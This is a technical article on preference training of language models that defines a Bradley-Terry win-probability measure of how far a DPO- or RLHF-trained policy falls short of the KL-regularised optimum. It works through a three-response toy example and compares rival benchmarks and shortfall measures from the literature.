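# Measuring how far a preference-trained policy falls short of the KL-regularised optimum, by Bradley-Terry win probability

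## Background: comparisons, rewards and trained policies

A language model that has only learned to continue text makes a poor assistant, so developers usually train it further on human comparisons. People pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training shifts the model towards the kind of answer they pick. Training also penalises the model for moving away from the starting model, in proportion to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two. The KL-regularised optimum is the one model that best balances human approval against this penalty. Training rarely reaches this optimum. One way to measure the shortfall is by how often people would prefer the optimum's answers to the trained model's answers on the same prompts. A rate of one half means that the two models are level, and the excess over one half is the preference gap.

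A *policy* π gives, for each prompt x, a probability distribution over responses y. Here, each policy is a language model. The *reference policy*, π_ref, is the model before preference training, and the *learned policy* is the model after it. The *target policy* is the KL-regularised optimum.

### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

A comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the winner. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. They published 64,832 of these comparisons. The summaries came from several sources, including the current policy, the initial policy and the people who had written the posts. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labellers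 instead ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs.

The labels are noisy. On a subset of the summary comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another only 73% of the time, and their labellers agreed with them 77% of the time. Whoever models such data therefore has to predict probabilities. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that each response has a numerical reward r and that the difference between two rewards fixes the odds:

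P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The sign ≻ means "wins against", and σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a win probability of σ(0) = 0.5. A lead of one point raises it to σ(1) = 0.731 and a lead of two points to σ(2) = 0.881, so the second point adds less than the first.

*Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) reports that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo seems to have been the first to propose the model, in 1929, for chess competitions. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed it in 1952, and Ford did so independently in 1957. In their version, each item has a positive "worth" w, and item i beats item j with probability w_i / (w_i + w_j). Setting r = log w gives the formula above. Bradley works through a taste test of four variations of one product. Tasters chose the second variation over the first in 112 of 140 comparisons, or 80%, and the fitted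 worths of 0.519 and 0.108 imply 83%. No taster compared the third variation with the fourth, but their fitted worths of 0.229 and 0.143 imply that the third would win 62% of the time. Using a single scale lets the model make such predictions, but it is also a risk because that scale has to account for every pair.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought the idea to deep reinforcement learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their labellers compared video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. The researchers likened the fitted reward to a chess player's Elo rating. They also assumed that 10% of labels were random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the choice, whereas under the plain Bradley-Terry model the chance of a mistaken label shrinks to zero as the difference in reward grows.

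All the calculations use a toy case with one prompt and three possible responses. The penalty weight β, introduced below, is 1.

| Response | Reward | Reference policy | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Training has moved a fifth of the probability from the worst response to the best and left the middle one alone.

The preference probabilities depend only on the differences between these rewards. If the rewards were 12, 11 and 10, A would still beat B with probability 0.731. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that, in general, adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the preference probabilities nor the target policy. We therefore cannot tell from comparisons within prompts whether a reward of 2 on one prompt is better than a reward of 1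 on another. The zero point is a convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for instance, set it so that the human-written summaries scored 0 on average. Rescaling the rewards, however, does change the probabilities. If every reward doubles, A's lead over B becomes two points and its chance of winning rises to 0.881.

### Expected reward and two distances

A policy's *expected reward* is the average reward of its responses, weighted by how often it produces them. The learned policy's expected reward is 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.1, and the reference policy's is 0.7. The zero point of the reward scale is arbitrary, so only the difference, 0.4, is informative.

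The *KL divergence* from p to q is the expected logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, with the expectation under p:

KL(p || q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y)).

For the learned policy and the reference, KL(π || π_ref) is 0.4 log 2 + 0.3 log 1 + 0.3 log 0.6 = 0.124, in natural logarithms. A typical response from the learned policy is therefore about e^0.124 = 1.13 times as likely under that policy as under the reference. KL divergence is zero only when the distributions agree, and infinite when p can produce a response that q cannot. Swapping the arguments gives a different value, KL(π_ref || π) = 0.117. The difference is small here but can be very large when one policy almost never gives a response that the other favours.

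*Total variation* (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, here ½(0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2. It is symmetric, lies between 0 and 1, and equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. In the example, the event "the response is A" has this largest difference, with probability 0.4 under one policy and 0.2 under the other. With many prompts, one computes either distance for each prompt and averages the results.

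### Two ways to train on comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two steps. Developers first fit a reward model, a neural network that assigns a score to each prompt and response, by making the observed labels as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model. For a chosen response y_w and a rejected one y_l, the loss is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), averaged over the data. Then they let the policy generate responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the policy to raise the *regularised objective*

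J_β(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π || π_ref),

usually with an algorithm named proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In the example the learned policy reaches 1.1 − 0.124 = 0.976 and the reference 0.7. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied this recipe to pretrained language models, and they took the KL penalty from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues. Their first results needed little data. After 5,000 comparisons on the style of a story's continuation, labellers preferred the trained model to the untrained one 86% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy near the sort of text on which the reward model has had practice.

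Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, fits the policy to the comparisons in one step. It rests on the fact that the target policy has an exact formula in terms of the reward. Turned round, that formula expresses the reward as β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and the extra term drops out because the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

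L_DPO(π) = −E log σ( β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

Suppose A beat C in a comparison. The learned policy has doubled the probability of A and multiplied that of C by 0.6, so the bracket is log 2 − log 0.6 = 1.204. The policy therefore implies that A beats C with probability σ(1.204) = 0.769, and its loss on this comparison is 0.262. The true probability is 0.881, so by this reading the policy has learned the right ordering but understates the strength of the preference.

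Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, point out that DPO yields mathematically the same optimal policy as RLHF with a Bradley-Terry reward. DPO is simpler to run because it needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh responses during training. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), it has become a standard alternative to RLHF for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

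At the optimum, a smaller β means a weaker penalty and a policy further from the reference, but actual training runs do not always follow this pattern. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained a four-billion-parameter model at several values of β with the learning rate fixed. Lowering β from 0.01 to 0.002 raised the final KL divergence from the reference from 0.54 to 0.83 per token (a token is a word or a piece of one). At still smaller values the divergence fell again, and at very small ones the policy hardly moved from its starting point. This happened because β also multiplies the gradient of the DPO loss, so a small β makes the updates smaller as well as the penalty weaker. Kruzhilov also found runs at different β whose loss curves nearly coincided while their KL divergences differed several-fold. Knowing β and seeing the loss fall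 is therefore not enough to tell how close the policy came to its target.

### The win probability between two policies

The Bradley-Terry model compares two responses. To compare two policies, draw a prompt, let each policy respond to it independently, and take the chance that the first response wins:

P(π ≻ π′) = E[σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))], with y from π and y′ from π′.

It is easiest to begin with single responses. Against the reference policy, response A meets another A with probability 0.2, B with 0.3 and C with 0.5, so it wins with probability 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.731 + 0.5 × 0.881 = 0.760. The same sum gives 0.569 for B and 0.355 for C. Weighting these by the learned policy's own probabilities gives

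P(π ≻ π_ref) = 0.4 × 0.760 + 0.3 × 0.569 + 0.3 × 0.355 = 0.581.

A win probability of 0.581 is a larger improvement than it may look, because even a policy that always gave the best response would reach only 0.76 against this reference. The reference sometimes gives that response too, and the labels are noisy.

A win rate computed from human labels estimates the same quantity. Stiennon and colleagues measured how often people preferred each policy's summaries to the human-written ones. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback won 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size without that training.

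Any policy has win probability 1/2 against itself. To see why, write the probability for one prompt as a sum over pairs:

P(π ≻ π) = Σ π(y) π(y′) P(y ≻ y′).

Swapping the names y and y′ leaves the total unchanged but turns P(y ≻ y′) into P(y′ ≻ y). Because one response must win, P(y ≻ y′) + P(y′ ≻ y) = 1, so the two versions add up to Σ π(y) π(y′) = 1. They are equal, so each is 1/2. In the example, the learned policy draws the same response twice with probability 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.34, and half of that, 0.17, counts as a win. It draws two different responses with probability 0.66, and by symmetry each side wins half of the time, which adds 0.33 and brings the total to 0.5. The argument requires only that the two win probabilities sum to one, which Calandriello and colleagues assume for preferences in general, so it does not depend on rewards. The same condition gives P(π′ ≻ π) = 1 −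 P(π ≻ π′), so the reference beats the learned policy with probability 0.419.

Beating the reference shows that training helped, but not how much better the policy could have become under the same objective. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues compared their trained policies with the optimal policy, which they could compute because the reward was a known automatic sentiment score rather than human judgement. Knowing the size of the shortfall helps a developer decide whether more data or longer training could still bring noticeably better answers, or whether only a different objective would. A win probability against the optimal policy measures the shortfall in the units of the original labels, as the share of comparisons that the learned policy would lose.

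## Choosing the policy to compare against

How far a trained model falls short depends on the policy it is compared against. The usual choice is the KL-regularised optimum, because it maximises J_β, the regularised objective used in training. A short derivation gives its formula and shows how much lower any other policy scores on J_β.

### The target and the cost of missing it

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. With the KL divergence written out, the regularised objective is one sum:

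J_β(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) ].

The reward r(y) equals β log e^(r(y)/β), so it can move inside the logarithm:

J_β(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)] ).

The expression in square brackets is positive for every response the reference can give, but it need not sum to one. Dividing by its total, Z = Σ π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β), turns it into a policy:

π*_β(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

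Now put Z π*_β(y) back in place of the bracket. The constant Z comes out of the sum and leaves

J_β(π) = β log Z − β KL(π || π*_β).

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree, so π*_β is the one maximiser, and its score is β log Z. Subtracting gives the identity

J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π) = β KL(π || π*_β).

The left side is the *regularised reward gap*. The identity holds for each prompt, and therefore on average over prompts. Rafailov and colleagues derive the same maximiser and credit the formula to earlier work, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview, also rewrites the objective as a KL divergence minus log Z. The derivation assumes that a policy can have any distribution over responses to each prompt.

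In the example, the weights π_ref(y) e^(r(y)) are 0.2 × 7.389 = 1.478 for A, 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815 for B and 0.5 for C. They add up to Z = 2.793, so the target policy is (0.529, 0.292, 0.179), with a regularised objective of log 2.793 = 1.027. The learned policy scores 0.976, which is 0.051 lower, and computing KL(π || π*_β) directly gives the same difference. The reference policy starts 0.327 below the target, so training has closed about 84% of the regularised gap, even though the learned policy gives the best response only 40% of the time, compared with 53% for the target.

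Adding a constant to every reward shifts every policy's score by the same amount, so unlike expected reward, the gap does not depend on the zero point of the reward scale.

The order of the arguments in KL(π || π*_β) also matters. The average runs over the learned policy's responses, so the divergence in the identity is larger when the policy often gives responses that the target rarely gives. A policy that always answers A has KL(π || π*_β) = −log 0.529 = 0.637. The reverse divergence, KL(π*_β || π), is infinite for that policy, because the target sometimes gives B or C and the policy never does.

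### When DPO's minimiser is the target

Both training routes aim at this policy. Whether DPO's loss actually leads back to it is easiest to check on one pair of responses, y and y′, with unlimited labels. Let p be the probability that y wins, and let m be the margin that the policy implies:

m = β log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] − β log[π(y′) / π_ref(y′)].

Response y wins in a share p of the labels and y′ wins in the rest, so the average loss on the pair is −p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m). Its derivative with respect to m is σ(m) − p, which is zero exactly when σ(m) = p. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this condition means m = r(y) − r(y′), and the target satisfies it for every pair.

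That argument requires that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the trainable policies include the target, and that the comparisons link all the responses. If people in the example compared only A with C, the loss would fix the ratio of those two probabilities at 0.4 × e² = 2.96 but leave B's probability undetermined. A policy that answers B 90% of the time and splits the rest between A and C in that ratio would have the same loss as the target. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes more generally that the optimal policy is not unique when there are too few constraints, and claims that this is almost always the case in practice.

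*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) examines what happens when the trainable policies do not include the target. Each policy implies a reward function, β log(π/π_ref). With unlimited data, DPO picks the policy whose implied preference probabilities are closest in KL divergence to the true ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. If some trainable policy implies the true rewards, the weights do not matter and DPO finds the target. Otherwise, the policy it picks depends on which pairs people compared and how often.

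Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue for a further condition. For every pair in the data, with y_w the response people prefer and y_l the other, they require

log[π_ref(y_w) / π_ref(y_l)] > −(r(y_w) − r(y_l)) / β.

This is equivalent to requiring that the target give the preferred response the higher probability. The requirement can fail when a strong penalty keeps the target close to a reference that ranks the two responses in the wrong order. In the example, the target at β = 2 is (0.353, 0.322, 0.325), which gives C a slightly higher probability than B although people prefer B. Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and reward maximisation have different objectives whenever this happens.

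That claim is too strong for data with Bradley-Terry labels. The proof that the condition is necessary relies on the loss falling when the preferred response is raised relative to the other, starting from the target. But it includes only the comparisons that the preferred response wins. C wins 27% of its comparisons with B, and raising B relative to C increases the loss on those. The two effects cancel at the target, where the slope σ(m) − p is zero, and because the loss is convex in m, no other margin gives a lower loss. If the data contained each pair in only one order, the loss would keep falling as the margin grew, and DPO would have no finite minimiser even where the condition holds.

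The paper's measurements are still useful because they describe the target. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1, the condition failed on 45.5% of preference pairs, so on those pairs the target gives the response people liked less a probability at least as high as the one they liked more. The reward term on the right of the inequality averaged 0.20, while the reference policy's log ratio had a standard deviation of 46.69. Yang and colleagues also deliberately made the reference worse by fine-tuning it on rejected responses, then trained from it on clean data. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by a language model, DPO won between 15% and 17% of comparisons after a correction for length. Their own method, constrained preference optimisation, won between 24% and 28%, but it moves the optimum by adding a reward for ranking each pair correctly. The result is consistent with the view that a bad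 reference makes a bad target, but it does not show that DPO fell short of its own target.

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) use learning theory to reach the same benchmark in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*. They wanted a benchmark for methods that train on a fixed set of comparisons. They first considered the Nash policy, which no opponent beats more than half of the time, but earlier work had shown that these methods cannot reach it in general. They instead chose the policy that minimises the expected loss on every pair separately, assuming that the trainable class contains such a policy. For the logistic loss, Bradley-Terry preferences and the reference policy in its usual place, this is the KL-regularised optimum. They measure the distance to it as KL(π*_β || π), which is 0.048 in the example. The identity uses the reverse divergence, which is 0.051.

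Their result also shows that the right benchmark depends on the method. Some methods leave the reference policy out of the loss. By the same reasoning, these methods lead to a policy proportional to e^(r(y)/β), which is (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) in the example. Models trained this way shouldn't be measured against π*_β, because their loss doesn't lead to it. In their summarisation experiments, Agarwal and colleagues found that leaving out the reference made the learned policy slightly but consistently worse.

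### Rival endpoints

Three other policies would be reasonable to compare against. Only two of them have separate rows, because the example places no limit on what a policy can represent.

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | J_β at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Learned | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 1.100 | 0.976 |
| Target | 0.529 | 0.292 | 0.179 | 1.350 | 1.027 |
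| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.000 | 0.391 |
| Optimum of regularised win probability | 0.256 | 0.317 | 0.427 | 0.829 | 0.816 |

**The greedy policy** always gives a response with the highest reward. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that under the Bradley-Terry model it has the highest possible win rate against every opponent. It doesn't depend on β or the reference, so two laboratories with different settings could measure their models against the same endpoint. But it ignores the KL penalty. In the example, its regularised score of 0.391 is worse than the untrained reference's, because always answering A gives a KL divergence of log 5 = 1.609. The greedy policy also beats the target in head-to-head comparisons, so a training run that reached its objective exactly would still show a shortfall. That shortfall would come from the penalty the developer chose,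 so it should not count as a failure of training.

Gopalan and colleagues compare DPO with **the best trainable policy**, the one that maximises J_β among those the network can represent. They do this because a real network has far fewer parameters than there are prompts and responses, so perhaps no setting of them produces π*_β. In their small example, three responses have rewards (1, 2, 0), the reference is uniform, and a single parameter θ sets the policy's probabilities in proportion to (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1). Raising the first response's probability therefore lowers that of the second, which is the best response. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third, DPO raises θ because the first usually wins, and expected reward falls below the reference's.

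If β = 10 and people compare only the first and third responses, DPO sets θ = 0.1, and expected reward drops from 1 to 0.968. The best trainable policy has θ of about −0.053 and an expected reward of 1.018. DPO's policy is 0.098 below the unrestricted target on the regularised objective. About a quarter of that gap, 0.025, would remain even with the best θ, and DPO's choice of θ accounts for the rest.

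This split is the best argument for the restricted endpoint, since it separates what more data or a different loss could fix from what only a different network could. But nobody can compute the best parameters for a large network. The endpoint also depends on what counts as a restriction on the policy class. Agarwal and colleagues count early stopping as one, which suits their analysis, but measuring the shortfall this way would let a developer stop training almost immediately and still find the model close to the best policy in its class. The unrestricted target stays the same when someone changes the network or the training schedule.

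**The optimum of regularised win probability.** Since the preference gap is itself a win probability, one could ask training to maximise that instead of reward. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) does so, against a fixed opponent μ and with the usual KL penalty. The derivation above carries over with P(y ≻ μ) in place of r(y), so the optimum is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ μ)/β). *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out a formula that covers this optimum and the target together:

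π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( E[Ψ(P(y ≻ y′))] / β ), with y′ from μ,

where Ψ is any non-decreasing function. Leaving the probability as it is gives IPO's optimum. Taking Ψ to be the inverse of σ turns each probability back into r(y) − r(y′), and averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, which gives π*_β.

Win probability has the advantage of needing no reward scale, and it makes sense even when preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. Zhang and Ranganath give a more principled defence of win rates. They require a policy's score to rise with the chance of winning when the prompt, response and opponent are all fixed, and a mixture's score to be the weighted average of its parts' scores. The only scores that meet both requirements are averages of an increasing function of the win probability. Expected reward is one of these, because under the Bradley-Terry model it corresponds to using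 the inverse of σ as the function. Their argument therefore rules out many other evaluations but gives no reason to prefer one of these two optima to the other. Without the KL penalty, both optima would be the greedy policy.

With the penalty, the two optima differ, mostly because rewards and win probabilities are on different scales. The rewards in the example span two points, while the probabilities of beating the reference span only 0.405, from 0.355 for C to 0.760 for A. At the same β, the penalty therefore weighs about five times as much against win probability. This is why IPO's optimum, in the last row of the table, is so close to the reference that the learned policy has already passed it. With β lowered to 0.2, IPO's optimum becomes (0.524, 0.303, 0.173), close to the reward-based target at β = 1. It still depends on the opponent, and using the greedy policy instead of the reference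 shifts it to (0.542, 0.256, 0.202) at the same β. The reward-based target doesn't depend on an opponent, so it is more convenient to compare against as long as the Bradley-Terry model holds.

Getting close to an objective's optimum may matter more than choosing the objective with the best optimum. In Zhang and Ranganath's experiments, success at optimising an objective predicted a model's performance better than design choices that changed the optimum did.

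### The two roles of β

β decides where the target is. Doubling the reward scale and β together would leave the target unchanged, since only r/β enters the formula. Holding the rewards fixed and varying β moves the target between the reference, at very large β, and the greedy policy, as β approaches zero. The learned policy in this table is the same throughout.

| β | Target (A, B, C) | KL(π ‖ π*_β) | Regularised reward gap |
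|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.353, 0.322, 0.325 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0.529, 0.292, 0.179 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| 0.5 | 0.801, 0.163, 0.037 | 0.537 | 0.268 |

The learned policy looks close to the KL-regularised optimum for β = 2 but far from the one for β = 0.5. A reported gap is therefore hard to interpret without its β, and the natural choice is the value used in training.

That value also depends on a convention about noise. Kruzhilov separates the weight on the KL penalty, λ, from the noise in people's labels, s, so that a response with reward r beats one with reward r′ with probability σ((r − r′)/s). DPO's loss should then use β = λ/s, and the usual formulation sets s to 1. Suppose the rewards in the example are correct but labellers are twice as noisy as assumed, so that s = 2 and A beats B only 62% of the time. DPO with β = 1 would treat the weaker preferences as smaller reward differences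 and move towards (0.353, 0.322, 0.325), the target for a penalty twice as heavy. It would need β = 0.5 to reach the λ = 1 target. Noisier labels and smaller reward differences have the same effect on comparisons, so comparisons alone determine only the ratio of reward difference to noise.

β also scales the training steps, as seen in Kruzhilov's runs. If Δ is the margin before it is multiplied by β, the gradient of DPO's loss with respect to Δ has size β σ(−βΔ), which is β/2 at the start. Kruzhilov models training as stopping once this size falls below some tolerance τ, so if β is below 2τ, the policy never leaves the reference. As β increases above 2τ, the final Δ rises to a peak near β = 4.6τ and then shrinks. In his main experiment the peak was near β = 0.003. Lowering β below such a peak moves the target further from the reference and also makes the policy move less, so the shortfall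 can grow for both reasons.

Notation for the KL penalty also differs between papers. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026), for example, multiplies the KL penalty by 1/β, so a larger β there means a weaker penalty.

### Near-certain preferences

The penalty that keeps the target near the reference weakens as people's preferences approach unanimity. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that beats another with probability p has a reward that is higher by log(p/(1 − p)). This difference is 2.2 at p = 0.9 and 6.9 at p = 0.999, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. The target multiplies the reference policy's odds of the preferred response over the other by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β), which also grows without limit for any fixed β.

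Suppose that A beats both B and C with probability p, that B and C are level with each other, and that the reference is as before. A's share under each optimum is then:

| p | Target, β = 1 | Target, β = 10 | IPO's optimum against the reference, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.692 | 0.237 | 0.272 |
| 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.333 | 0.292 |
| 1 − 10⁻⁹ | 1.000 | 0.665 | 0.292 |

A larger β delays the collapse onto A but cannot prevent it. IPO's optimum does not collapse, because a win probability cannot exceed 1, so the odds can change by at most a factor of e^(1/β). This is the best reason to prefer IPO's optimum as an endpoint for tasks with clear right answers. The KL-regularised target is close to the greedy policy on those tasks, and the argument that it respects the penalty is much weaker.

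Finite data can produce a similar collapse even when the true preferences are not near-certain. In the original example A beats C with probability 0.881, so if people compare them three times, A wins all three with probability 0.68. The labels are then unanimous, and DPO's loss on that pair keeps falling as the margin grows. According to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, the case for IPO is that DPO overfits the data when preferences are deterministic or nearly so, and in effect ignores the penalty. Calandriello and colleagues add that DPO removes a source of regularisation, the separately trained reward model. Unlike DPO's loss, IPO's squared loss on a unanimous pair is smallest at a finite log-ratio margin, 1/(2β).

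A measured gap means different things for the two kinds of collapse. If people are almost unanimous, the target is nearly deterministic, and a policy that spreads its answers falls short of it. If three labels agree only by chance, the true target is still (0.529, 0.292, 0.179), and a policy that always answers A has overshot it.

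## Defining the gap as a win probability

The preference gap of a policy π is

S(π) = P(π*_β ≻ π) − 1/2.

A positive value means that people prefer the target's answers more often than not, and a policy that has reached the target scores 0.

### The gap in the example

The target policy is (0.529, 0.292, 0.179) and the learned policy is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Each response has its own chance of beating the learned policy:

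- A: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.881 = 0.684
- B: 0.4 × 0.269 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.731 = 0.477
- C: 0.4 × 0.119 + 0.3 × 0.269 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.278

Weighting these by how often the target gives each response yields

P(π*_β ≻ π) = 0.529 × 0.684 + 0.292 × 0.477 + 0.179 × 0.278 = 0.551.

So S = 0.051, and the target would win about 551 of every 1,000 comparisons. The same number also comes from the differences between the two policies. Since P(π ≻ π) = 1/2,

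S(π) = Σ [π*_β(y) − π(y)] P(y ≻ π).

The target assigns A a probability 0.129 higher than the learned policy does, B a probability 0.008 lower and C a probability 0.121 lower. Nearly all of the gap therefore comes from the probability of about 0.12 that training should have moved from C to A but did not.

The reference policy has a gap of 0.132, so by this measure training has closed 61% of the distance to the target, compared with 84% of the regularised reward gap. The two figures differ because, close to the target, the regularised gap shrinks with the square of the remaining difference in probabilities, while S shrinks in proportion to that difference. A developer who watches only the regularised gap will therefore conclude sooner than one who watches S that training is nearly finished.

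### Precedents

No published definition seems to match S exactly, but both of its parts are already in use. S measures a shortfall as a win probability minus one half, and it uses the KL-regularised optimum as the policy to compare against.

Measuring a shortfall by win probability is common in dueling bandits, where a learner repeatedly picks two options, called arms, sees only which one wins, and tries to settle on the best. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) gives a common definition of the learner's regret, citing papers by Yue and Joachims from 2009 onwards. The regret at each step is the average of the best arm's probabilities of beating each of the two chosen arms, minus one half. A learner that compares the best arm with itself has no regret. If the learner draws both arms from a policy π, its expected regret per step is P(greedy ≻ π) − 1/2,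 which is 0.184 for the learned policy in the example. Replacing the best arm with the target gives S.

An even closer formula comes from research that treats training as a game between two policies. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines the suboptimality of π against an opponent μ as

SubOpt(π, μ) = 1/2 − [P(π ≻ μ) − λ KL(π || π_ref) + λ KL(μ || π_ref)].

With λ = 0 and the target as the opponent, this suboptimality equals S, because 1/2 − P(π ≻ π*_β) = P(π*_β ≻ π) − 1/2. But the paper keeps the penalties and uses the opponent that makes the suboptimality largest. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) obtains the same type of quantity by halving a "duality gap", a standard measure of how far a strategy is from equilibrium.

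The penalties make a large difference. With λ = 1, the most damaging opponent for the learned policy is (0.257, 0.314, 0.429), which is close to the reference. It would win only 44.5% of comparisons, but its KL penalty is 0.111 smaller, which more than offsets the lost comparisons and leaves a suboptimality of 0.056. The target scores 0.204 on this measure, worse than the learned policy, because the target is not the game's endpoint.

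The other half of the definition uses the KL-regularised optimum as the benchmark, which is standard in learning theory. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, study how to train a model on users' corrections to its drafts. They "compete with this KL-regularized optimal policy" and measure the shortfall as a difference in the regularised objective, with the expected cost of editing in place of reward. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, use the same measure under the Bradley-Terry model, although their learner sees only which of two responses won, never a reward. For preferences that no reward explains, they instead measure performance against the most damaging opponent in the game. S uses the same optimum as Wang and colleagues do under Bradley-Terry, but expresses the distance to it in comparisons won.

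### Other measures of the shortfall

Several other measures of the gap are in use, and they can differ even on which policy is best. The table gives each measure at β = 1 for the learned policy, a policy that matches the target exactly, and the greedy policy.

| Measure | Learned | Target | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference gap, S | 0.051 | 0 | −0.136 |
| Anchored gap against the reference | 0.051 | 0 | −0.128 |
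| Gap to the best win probability against the reference | 0.179 | 0.128 | 0 |
| Expected reward below the target's | 0.250 | 0 | −0.650 |
| Expected reward below the greedy policy's | 0.900 | 0.650 | 0 |
| Regularised reward gap | 0.051 | 0 | 0.637 |

The *anchored gap* is the difference between two win probabilities against a fixed opponent. The target beats the reference with probability 0.632 and the learned policy beats it with probability 0.581, a difference of 0.051. This is so close to S because S is itself an anchored gap, with the learned policy as the opponent:

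- anchored gap: Σ [π*_β(y) − π(y)] P(y ≻ π_ref)
- preference gap: Σ [π*_β(y) − π(y)] P(y ≻ π)

The two sums differ only in the opponent, which hardly matters in the example. An opponent that always answers C gives a gap of 0.047, one that always answers B gives 0.058, and any other opponent that chooses among the three responses gives a gap between those values. But a much weaker opponent would make the gap almost disappear. If it always gave a response with reward −5, both policies would win more than 99% of the time and the gap would be 0.0007. An anchored gap is convenient when a laboratory wants to compare many models but collect labels against only one opponent, as long as that opponent is good enough to win a reasonable share of comparisons.

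Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, also compare policies through the reference, but with a different endpoint. They take the highest win probability against the reference that any trainable policy can reach, and subtract the learned policy's win probability. With no limits on the policy, the greedy policy is best, with a win probability of 0.760, so the gap is 0.179. This measure needs neither a reward nor the Bradley-Terry model, and Xu and colleagues use it for the case where that model fails. It suits a developer who regards the KL penalty as a training aid and cares only about winning comparisons. Like any measure with a greedy endpoint, it counts the effect of the KL penalty as a shortfall in training, so a policy that reached the KL-regularised optimum exactly would still show a gap of 0.128. Their bound for their method therefore includes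 a term that grows with β, and their proof that the gap vanishes as data accumulate lets β shrink to zero.

Where the Bradley-Terry model does hold, they use the shortfall in expected reward from the best policy, which is 0.900 here. He, Yuan and Gu (2024) use it too in *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, and the greedy policy is the natural comparison for their method. They run DPO in rounds, using each round's policy as the reference for the next. Two exact rounds at β = 1 multiply the original reference probabilities by e^(2r), which gives the target for β = 0.5. Further rounds keep lowering the effective β, so the sequence approaches the greedy policy. He and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a policy class that contains every update, the reward shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T after T rounds. S at the original β would be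 misleading for such a method because it would turn negative in later rounds.

If we measure from the target instead, the expected reward gap is 1.350 − 1.100 = 0.250. Reward gaps are easy to compute with a reward model, and they keep growing after win probabilities level off. Raising a response's chance of beating a given opponent from 0.9 to 0.999, for example, requires a reward increase of 4.7. This sensitivity is useful when the difference between rare and very rare failures matters, but if the reward model is least accurate at the extremes, a few inflated scores can dominate the average.

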